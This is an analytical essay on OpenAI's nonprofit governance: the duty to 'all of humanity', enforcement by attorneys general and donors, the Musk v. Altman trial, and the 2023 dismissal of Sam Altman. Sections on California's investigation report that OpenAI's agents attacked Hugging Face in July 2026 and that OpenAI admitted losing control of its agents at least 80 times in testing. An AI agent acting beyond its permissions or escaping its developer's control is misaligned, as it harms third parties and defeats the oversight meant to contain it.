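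| Kind of board | What the directors must pursue | If they believe a legal release would pay in the long run but do more public harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Long-term value for stockholders | They should release |
| PBC | A balance of three interests | They may release or refuse |
| Charity for the benefit of humanity | The stated purpose | They must refuse |

OpenAI Group is a PBC, but its 2025 terms put it in the last row on safety and security, where its directors may consider only the mission. The three rows would differ less in court than in the table, because judges see the reasons that directors record. An ordinary company's board can nearly always record a fear of lawsuits, just as a charity's board can record a hope of paying for research. The standards therefore mainly constrain directors who are honest with themselves about what they believe.

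### Who counts as humanity?

An honest director still has to decide what it means for AGI to benefit "all of humanity". If every single person must end up better off, the mission fails if even one worker permanently loses his livelihood. If only the total matters, the mission allows terrible harm to a few million people as long as billions of others gain a little. If everyone must get a fair share, somebody has to decide what is fair. OpenAI's one-sentence mission doesn't specify which of these readings applies.

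Trustees face smaller versions of this problem, and trust law requires them to be impartial. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, a trustee with several beneficiaries must act impartially and give due regard to their respective interests. If a trust pays its income to a widow for life and then passes to her children, the trustee can't buy only high-yield assets that will be worthless when the children inherit, or only shares that pay her no dividends. Impartiality doesn't require equal treatment, however. In *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999), England's Court of Appeal accepted that pension trustees may prefer some members to others, as long as they use their power for its proper purpose and consider what is relevant and nothing else.

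The duty applies to OpenAI's nonprofit only by analogy, because the court in *Oberly* preferred corporate law to trust law for charitable corporations. The duty is still a useful guide to what a judge could review.

A duty of impartiality helps most when users gain and bystanders bear the risk. Users complain when a product is late or clumsy, but bystanders may not learn that they were in danger until something has gone wrong. If a board approved a coding model because customers loved it, and never asked whether it could help criminals break into hospital computers, it would have ignored a class of people, and a judge could see this from the minutes. Leaving bystanders exposed to a risk that a cheap safeguard would have removed would also be evidence of partiality.

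Rich and poor countries are harder to compare, because their interests aren't simply opposed. A medical chatbot is worth more where doctors are scarce, but the same places may have the least money to repair damage from a cyberattack or support people who lose their jobs. An impartial board would have to consider those countries, and might charge them less or help them prepare before a release. How much revenue it should give up to do this is a separate question, and trust law has no rule on whether a gain to a poor person should count for more than the same gain to a rich one.

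When the interests of present and future people conflict, a small change in the discount rate can reverse a board's decision. Suppose releasing a model would save one million lives this year but cause ten million deaths a century from now. A board that discounts future lives by 1 percent a year would count the later deaths as about 3.7 million and hold the model back. At 3 percent, it would count them as about 520,000 and release it. Trustees discount future money because money earns interest in the meantime. That reason doesn't apply to lives, so discounting them needs another justification, such as doubt about whether the later deaths will happen. Impartiality rules out ignoring future people, but it doesn't determine what the discount rate should be. The decision may also change which people are born, which trustees rarely have to consider.

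Even people alive today can differ in how they should weigh AGI's early benefits against its safety. A dying patient might sensibly accept a risk from AGI that her healthy neighbour would not. An impartial board would first look for a way to help one without endangering the other, perhaps by giving medical researchers early access to the model while delaying its general release. If there were no such option, the board would have to choose, and either choice could be impartial.

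### A duty to everyone, or to no one

The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that nobody can maximise several conflicting things at once. A manager who must serve employees, customers and shareholders, with no rule for trading off their interests, has no principled way to decide between them. Outsiders can't tell whether she has done well, so she ends up accountable to none of these groups. Jensen proposed a single measure instead, the long-run value of the firm.

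In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued that directors who are free to weigh everybody's interests have little reason to use this freedom for anyone except shareholders and themselves, and that it makes them harder to hold to account. They surveyed companies whose heads had signed a 2019 statement committing large American companies to serve all their stakeholders. Of the 48 companies that answered, only one said that its board had approved the decision to sign, which Bebchuk and Tallarita took to suggest that the signatories didn't expect to change much. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that is a shareholder in the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas of a related worry, that PBC boards can invoke several competing aims and so shield their decisions from real scrutiny.

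This objection is strong against the PBC, whose directors can justify almost any informed decision by one of the three interests. It is weaker against a charity, which formally serves a single purpose. Even a vague purpose rules out a good deal. For example, a charity director who votes for a release because it will enrich her has breached her duty, however "humanity" is defined, much as Salmon breached his. But humanity includes many people with conflicting interests, so a director who votes for a release because she wants to be remembered as one of the people who built AGI can always point to somebody who benefits.

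The usual reply is that a court can judge a narrow purpose. A judge doesn't need a theory of fairness to see that an eye hospital has left its mission if it stops treating eyes. Cooley similarly advises PBCs to choose a specific purpose, because a vague or aspirational one makes it harder for directors to show which groups they considered and why. An AI charity could bind itself, for example, not to release any model that independent testers had found able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A judge could then find a breach with little more than the testers' report and the release date.

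Narrow purposes have their own dangers. A developer could follow the rule on weapons and still help one government dominate all the others. Purposes also go out of date. A board that took the open-source aim in OpenAI's 2015 certificate too literally might publish a model it believed was dangerous. A charity can't simply rewrite its purpose when the wording becomes inconvenient, and if it could, donors and the public would lose most of their protection.

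A broad mission with specific prohibitions under it would avoid some of this trouble. The Charter partly does this by promising to avoid uses of AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", although a judge would still struggle with "unduly". Prohibitions also suit humanity as a beneficiary, because people disagree about how to share the gains from AGI, but nearly all of them have an interest in not dying in a disaster it causes. A duty to prevent such a disaster therefore requires fewer choices between groups than a duty to spread the benefits does. Some choices remain, since the dying patient may still prefer to take the risk.

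### Are there already trustees of humanity?

Some international lawyers believe that governments already owe a duty to humanity. Eyal Benvenisti, in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), argued that states must take account of the foreigners whom their decisions affect. A dam, for instance, can ruin farmers downstream who have no vote in the country that built it. In his view, a state should consider such people's interests and give them a hearing, but it may still put its own citizens first.

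Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent gave the idea a more general basis in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). They argue that fiduciary duties arise wherever one party holds discretionary power over others who are vulnerable to it, and that the holder may use this power only on behalf of those people. On this view, states hold their sovereign powers on behalf of the people under their jurisdiction and, together with other states, on behalf of humanity. They use the theory to explain why international law forbids every state to practise slavery or torture, whatever treaties it has signed.

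If power and vulnerability are enough to create the duty, it is hard to confine it to governments. The directors of a company with AGI could hold power over billions of people who never chose to deal with it. A charity might even be a better trustee than a state in one respect, because it has no citizens to favour. But the legal argument for extending the duty beyond governments is weak. The theory is contested even for states, and it concerns powers that international law gives them. A Delaware court would look to a charity's certificate of incorporation, not to a theory of sovereignty. Benvenisti's modest procedural duties are easier to extend. A board wouldn't need a court's permission to hear from people outside its own country before a major release and publish its reasons.

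Criddle and Fox-Decent's premise also raises a doubt about control by a charity. If power over everyone is legitimate only when its holder can claim to act in their name, good intentions and careful decisions don't make a board's power legitimate. A charity's directors could fulfil their duties of care, loyalty and obedience and still be unable to tell a farmer in Kenya why they were deciding for him. The attorneys general who negotiated OpenAI's restructuring agreements have a public mandate, but only from the voters of California and Delaware.

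## Who can enforce the duty if the board neglects it?

The same two attorneys general are also best placed to take OpenAI's nonprofit directors to court. Anyone who sues needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim, and members of the public usually don't have it against a charity. If the directors of a children's hospital spent its money on a golf course, the neighbours could complain to the attorney general or to a newspaper. But if the neighbours sued, a judge would probably dismiss the case without deciding whether the directors had misused the money.

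The main reason for limiting who can sue a charity is practical. Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* explains that letting anyone sue on the public's behalf would cause too much chaos. If the beneficiary is humanity, one person could sue OpenAI for releasing a model too early and another for releasing it too late, and the charity would have to pay lawyers to answer both lawsuits.

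Courts sometimes make an exception for a small group with a special interest in the charity. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), a court in Washington, D.C., let elderly women eligible for a place in a charitable home challenge its trustees' plan to sell the building. Such a group is easy to define and unlikely to flood the courts with lawsuits, unlike the world's eight billion people.

### What attorneys general can do, and with how many people

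An attorney general can demand a charity's documents, sue to recover its property and ask a judge to remove its directors. An attorney general can also intervene before a deal closes. In December 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told a federal court that she was reviewing whether OpenAI's restructuring plan was consistent with its charitable purpose and its directors' fiduciary duties.

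California's attorney general can also authorise a private party, called a relator, to sue a charity. The relator pays the lawyers, while the attorney general keeps control and can take over the case or drop it. This helps when the attorney general's office is short of staff, but not when the attorney general doesn't want a lawsuit. In November 2024, Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company, tried to bring in Attorney General Rob Bonta as an "involuntary plaintiff". Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from the case.

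Outsiders without permission to sue can only write letters, which do not oblige an attorney general to act. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the advocacy group Public Citizen urged both offices to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta about a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which several OpenAI leaders held shares. ArcaMax quotes the coalition's claim that California's law on self-dealing by charity directors applied to the deal.

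States employ few people to supervise charities. A survey published in 2016 by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 355 full-time staff doing this work in state offices nationwide, and nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time employee for it. The United States had more than a million charities at the time, or roughly 3,000 for each employee. These figures are ten years old, and a national average is a poor guide to what a large state can do in a case it prioritizes. But they suggest that most charities could neglect their purpose for years before anyone in government noticed.

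Bonta and Jennings are also elected, so they have to think about voters and jobs. An August 2026 report cited by the Los Angeles Times found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. An attorney general who forced OpenAI to slow down, or drove it to Texas, would risk some of that revenue.

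The October 2025 settlement hints at this. The California Attorney General's Office listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions Bonta had won, alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety. A charity for all of humanity has no obvious reason to prefer one state, but the commitment also has a legitimate purpose, since it keeps OpenAI within reach of the office that supervises it.

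Political pressure from voters doesn't always favour the company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company. He announced this in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which also mentions a letter from a bipartisan group of attorneys general asking Congress to regulate large AI models. But political pressure still makes supervision depend on what the public happens to be worried about.

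### Directors, donors and the tax authority

A charity's directors can see its records and sue colleagues who break their duties, but those colleagues may remove them from the board. Debra Turner's fellow directors at a San Diego foundation didn't re-elect her after she sued them. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that she could continue her case. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so a dissenting director can't be certain of the same protection and would need to sue while still on the board.

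Donors are in a weaker position. Most give up any say over their money when they donate it, and a donor can't sue just because a charity spent her gift differently than she expected. She needs a binding commitment from the charity to use it for something specific. For example, a donor who gives a university $1 million for its general work can't sue because it spent the money on a football stadium. But if the university accepted the money on condition that it went to cancer research, she may be able to enforce that condition.

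A donor's right to enforce the conditions of a gift protects those conditions, not the charity's whole mission. If a donor had given OpenAI money on condition that it publish all its models, she might sue to force the release of a model that the board believed was dangerous. Donors are therefore useful enforcers only when their conditions match what the public needs.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit a charity and tax insiders who take too much from it. If a public charity overpays its chief executive by $1 million, the executive owes a tax of $250,000 and must return the excess. If the executive doesn't return it, they owe another $2 million. The IRS can also revoke the charity's tax exemption.

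The IRS can't dismiss a director, stop the release of an AI model or order a board to follow its mission. Revoking the exemption also punishes the charity rather than the people who misled it. And because tax law is mostly about who gets the money, the IRS would have few grounds to act against a board that approved a reckless release without enriching anybody.

Tax rules may even encourage a board to give up control. In February 2022, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, partly aimed at removing the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". The phrase appears in a January 2026 court ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The risk is probably that a charity that controls a very profitable company can be suspected of operating for private gain, and giving up control is one way to remove that suspicion.

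### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

The rules are different for OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, and those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need only 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

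OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the 2 percent stake needed to sue while the company was private would have cost about $17 billion. If OpenAI listed on a stock market, a $2 million stake would be enough, which a small pension fund or a few wealthy critics could afford. People harmed by a product would still have no claim under this section unless they bought shares.

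This would make lawsuits more common, but they would not necessarily help the mission. Investors who buy OpenAI shares mostly want the price to rise, so they are at least as likely to complain about too much caution as about too little. The safe harbour would also protect directors who make informed and disinterested decisions.

The OpenAI Foundation, with its 26 percent stake, met the threshold too. It has little need to sue, because it can remove OpenAI Group's directors. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If those nine neglected the mission, the Foundation would have to rely largely on them to remove themselves.

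### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's donors, made the longest attempt to enforce its founding promises in court. He gave the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including the rent for its offices. He left its board in February 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. On August 5, 2024, he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California.

By November, Musk had expanded the complaint to 26 claims and added Microsoft as a defendant. The most important claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone hands over property for a specific charitable purpose and intends that purpose to be binding. An ordinary gift to a charity for its general purposes doesn't create one. So the case was about whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts and whether OpenAI had broken them, not directly about whether OpenAI's directors had served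 humanity.

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI's conversion while the case went on. The federal judge hearing the case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused on March 4, 2025. In the part of his request about competition, Musk accused OpenAI and Microsoft of telling investors not to fund xAI. She noted in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the evidence for this was mainly three news articles and that xAI had raised more than $11 billion regardless.

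The judge found the charitable trust claim harder to decide. Musk had no signed gift agreement, only emails and public statements about the founders' intentions. She called whether these had created a trust a "toss-up" (quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*), which isn't enough for an injunction. But she thought the public interest was serious enough to offer him an early trial on this claim. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, the journalist Garrison Lovely read the ruling as a signal that the claim could succeed if the right person brought it.

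Dana Brakman Reiser, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, had called Musk "surely the wrong person" to enforce the duty, because donated money no longer belongs to the donor. Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in her ruling of January 15, 2026, which sent the case to trial. She relied on a 1964 California Supreme Court decision that let some of a charity's trustees sue, partly because the attorney general couldn't watch every charity alone. She also cited a 2005 case in which a donor was allowed to sue after paying for a professorship in heart and lung surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university had taken the money but hadn't hired anyone qualified.

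OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any right to complain because he had donated mostly through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at companies such as Fidelity and Vanguard, which take legal ownership of the money and let the donor recommend where it should go. The judge replied that accepting this argument would leave a large share of charitable trusts that only the state could enforce.

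She left the question of whether Musk had attached terms to his funding to be settled at trial. He said there were two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would stay a nonprofit. There was evidence for the second. In September 2017, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit company within three months, "then it was a lie".

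Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's foundation. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business.

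The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given his money without conditions. They said he had wanted control of OpenAI, had tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla, and had sued only after OpenAI had succeeded without him and he had a competing company to protect.

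On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, about the time limit. Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim, so his August 2024 suit was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021.

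The documents made this difficult for Musk. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He answered that the breach was not complete until 2023, when a $10 billion Microsoft investment removed the caps on profit. He also said that the early disclosures had hidden how much had changed. OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all its employees into the subsidiary, and the ruling found no evidence that Altman had told him about the transfer.

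The jury was only advisory because Musk sought remedies that a judge decides. Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) noted that an appeal could be difficult, because appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact and the time limit depended on what Musk knew. He also couldn't appeal right away because part of the case was still open, so on May 19 he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review written after the parties'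 August filings, reports that the judge hadn't yet granted it and that Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal. The competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing, and MLex (2026) reported in July that the judge had appointed a mediator to help settle them.

The case left nearly every question about OpenAI's mission undecided. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether they came with the terms he described, or whether OpenAI had broken those terms. Nor did they decide whether the 2019 subsidiary or the 2025 restructuring was lawful, and they had no reason to consider whether the nonprofit's directors had fulfilled their fiduciary duties. So neither the verdict nor the embarrassing notes settles whether OpenAI breached its obligations.

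The ruling on standing may be the most useful part for other donors, although a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. The verdict is a warning about when to sue. OpenAI changed in steps, in 2019, 2023 and 2025, and each step looked modest compared with the one before. A donor may have little evidence at the first step but may be too late to sue by the last.

California's attorney general has longer to sue than Musk did. State law gives him ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the verdict against Musk doesn't stop Bonta or his successor from suing over the events of 2019 as late as 2029. Either would have to explain the change of position, however, because the office has already investigated OpenAI and agreed not to oppose its restructuring.

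### Is supervision by attorneys general too weak?

The best evidence that the attorneys general can enforce the duty is that OpenAI dropped its December 2024 plan for the nonprofit to give up control in exchange for tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI did this in May 2025, even though SoftBank could cut its $30 billion pledge by $10 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI said it made the decision after talking to civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general.

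Neither attorney general had sued. Musk, the world's richest man, had by then spent nine months in court without winning an order. We can't tell how much of the change was due to the attorneys general, because his lawsuit and the open letters were putting pressure on OpenAI at the same time. But the critics behind them were asking the two officials to use a power that the critics themselves didn't have. If the attorneys general hadn't had that power, OpenAI could probably have ignored most of the letters.

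The episode is less informative about a board that simply neglects its duty. OpenAI wanted to complete a huge transaction by a deadline, and its investors needed to know that no attorney general would later try to undo it. This gave Bonta and Jennings a strong bargaining position. When directors skim a safety report or never ask for one, there is no deal for an attorney general to hold up, and the attorney general may not hear about the neglect until something goes wrong.

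Even when a problem is public, legal action can take too long to stop a disaster that happens in a weekend. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued on November 16, about four months after the announcement, which is quick for a lawsuit of this size. According to his office, OpenAI had by then admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, says that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has cooperated with his office.

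Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. But the case alleges public nuisance and deception, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He could bring the same kind of case against a developer owned entirely by investors. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and Florida's suit also names the Foundation. If lawsuits like these are what keep a developer careful, the charity adds little further protection.

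A judge in a nuisance case asks whether the company endangered the public. Charity law also lets the attorney general ask whether the directors put the mission first, and seek their removal if they didn't. That power is valuable because the directors can't be voted out, but Bonta would have to be willing to use it against a board whose structure he had accepted a year earlier.

Some of OpenAI's critics want him to act before the company sells shares to the public. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition called on him to revisit the 2025 agreement and warned that the unresolved questions were a liability for future investors too. She has a point about the timing, because OpenAI needs investors to believe that its structure is secure, and an attorney general's doubts would carry unusual weight before a listing. A judge will find it much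 harder to undo that structure once thousands of new shareholders have paid for it.

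## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive?

A charity's directors can dismiss a chief executive with a single vote, while a lawsuit takes months. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days they had agreed to take him back.

### Who sat on the board

The nonprofit had six directors that autumn. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were independent and held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. Three more directors had left earlier in the year, and nobody had replaced them.

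These departures made the dismissal possible. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He and the three independent directors formed a majority of four. The bylaws let them remove a fellow director without cause, and they controlled the whole business through the nonprofit. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat or veto.

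### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in their work, but it gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was supposed to stay at the company but quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including that of the director of research.

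Over the weekend, investors led by Microsoft pushed for Altman's return, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever, who disagreed with Toner, remembered her answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission.

The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Sutskever didn't want the merger, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. He said that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very quickly. This may be the closest that the board of a leading AI developer has come to joining a rival instead of competing with it. But the directors were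 trying to resolve a crisis, and nothing suggests that they thought Anthropic was about to reach AGI.

By Sunday night, talks about Altman's return had broken down. The board replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team.

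On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Particle News puts the final number of signatures at roughly 738, while *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts it at more than 750. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so at least 95 percent signed by either count. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in the board's actions, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that Monday in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

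Many of the signatories had money at stake that week. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Aprill and colleagues cite a report from the day after the dismissal that the sale was in jeopardy. An employee with $2 million of shares to sell could expect to lose much of that money if the company fell apart.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman returned without board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer at board meetings.

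### What came out later

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its powers but hastily, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The lawyers concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

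This finding is weaker than it first appears. Conduct that didn't mandate removal could still have justified it, because a board may remove a chief executive it no longer trusts. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check the lawyers' reasoning. The committee that commissioned it consisted of Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, though that doesn't prove bias.

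Toner, one of the former directors, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also accused him of giving them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Much of this came up again under oath in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, where the verdict decided only whether he had sued in time. According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), Toner described "a pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned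 that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it.

Murati's evidence bears most directly on safety. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. This doesn't contradict WilmerHale's finding, which was about the board's reasons for dismissing Altman. But if her account is right, the problem of candour had affected the safety process, and a board can't judge whether a release is safe if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells the people running the review.

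Altman denied being dishonest and told the court that the trouble came from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and its successor "would work with me". According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer also pressed him about vetting the new directors with Nadella's approval. If Altman and OpenAI's largest investor did help choose the new directors, they had a say in who would supervise them.

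### Why the board's legal power wasn't enough

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how someone with the right to decide can end up approving whatever a subordinate proposes. In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects, some of which would be disastrous. The boss has probability E of learning which projects are good, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his suggestion, because their interests partly overlap and choosing blindly could be disastrous.

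The subordinate therefore has real control in a share (1 − E) × e of cases. Suppose a board knows enough to judge 20 percent of decisions for itself (E = 0.2), while the chief executive knows enough to judge 90 percent (e = 0.9). The chief executive then effectively makes 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the decisions, although the board keeps the right to make them all.

The board's complaint about candour fits this model well. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive, and if he tells them less, E falls and his real control grows. The directors were trying to regain some of that control by dismissing Altman.

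But the model doesn't explain why they failed. In the model, the subordinate carries out whatever project the boss chooses. OpenAI's board could appoint any chief executive it liked, but the 700 people who had to carry out its decision could leave together instead of working for him.

Microsoft made it much easier for OpenAI's staff to leave. It supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to most of its technology, so staff could expect to continue similar work at Microsoft. Nadella testified that he had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology" because he feared that Altman and Brockman would start a competing company (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

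The offer also weakened the board's moral case. If the staff had only resigned, the directors could have argued that a smaller OpenAI, or none at all, was better for humanity than one whose chief executive they couldn't supervise. But once the staff could move to Microsoft, holding firm would probably have put the same people to work on the same technology for investors, with no charity overseeing them. Toner's answer to the executives was right in principle, since a charity may sometimes serve its purpose best by closing, but the offer made it much harder to defend that weekend.

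No court or contract forced the directors to reverse their decision. They could have kept Shear as chief executive and let the staff leave, but they had no way to uphold the decision without consequences they considered unacceptable.

### Would a better-prepared board have won?

One explanation is that nonprofit control can't survive when staff and investors have this much money at stake. Aprill and colleagues write that the employees' protest might have meant more if they hadn't stood to profit from the company's valuation. They conclude that Altman had gathered so much power, inside the company and in Silicon Valley, that he, not the board, was in charge. If this is right, better preparation would have changed little, because even a board with perfect evidence would have faced employees about to sell their shares and an investor ready to hire them.

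Sutskever's conduct doesn't fit this explanation neatly. According to Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he held about $4 billion in vested shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, nearly 5 percent of the company at the price of the planned sale. He testified that he later backed Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and that he hadn't been worried about losing his equity. Other employees may also have signed out of loyalty, because they believed in the work, or because everyone around them was signing. We can't tell from the signatures which motive was strongest, because more than 95 percent of the workforce signed, leaving hardly any dissenters to compare with the rest.

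The signatories also never had to act on their threat to resign. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and some of them might have stayed under a new chief executive they respected.

Another explanation is that this particular board did its job badly. Toner testified, according to Field and Lopatto's summary, that the directors hadn't let Altman or Brockman give their side, hadn't pulled their personnel files, and had taken no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. Sutskever got most of the screenshots in his memo from Murati and didn't check her accounts with the other people involved. He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear reason for it, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s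 OpenAI Ouster*.

Murati provides the best support for this view. She was one of the main sources of the evidence against Altman, and the board had just made her interim chief executive. Yet according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. If the directors couldn't keep her support, they were unlikely to persuade hundreds of people who had never seen the memo.

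On this view, a better-prepared board could have won. It would have interviewed the witnesses, found a successor willing to defend the decision, and had an explanation ready for the staff on Friday afternoon. It would also have worked out beforehand what Microsoft could do.

However, more preparation would have meant consulting more people, any of whom could have warned Altman, and he might then have rallied investors before the vote. Sutskever had withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The directors could have suspended Altman while outside lawyers investigated, but his staff might have revolted over that too. The board therefore had a reasonable motive for secrecy, but that motive doesn't excuse having so little to say once the decision was public.

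Finally, the dismissal may have been a mistake. Much of the evidence was second-hand, Altman had no chance to answer it, and the outside lawyers didn't think his conduct required removal. If so, the staff and investors corrected an error, and a better-prepared board would have seen that its case was weak and kept him. The episode would then be little evidence of how a board with good grounds to act would fare.

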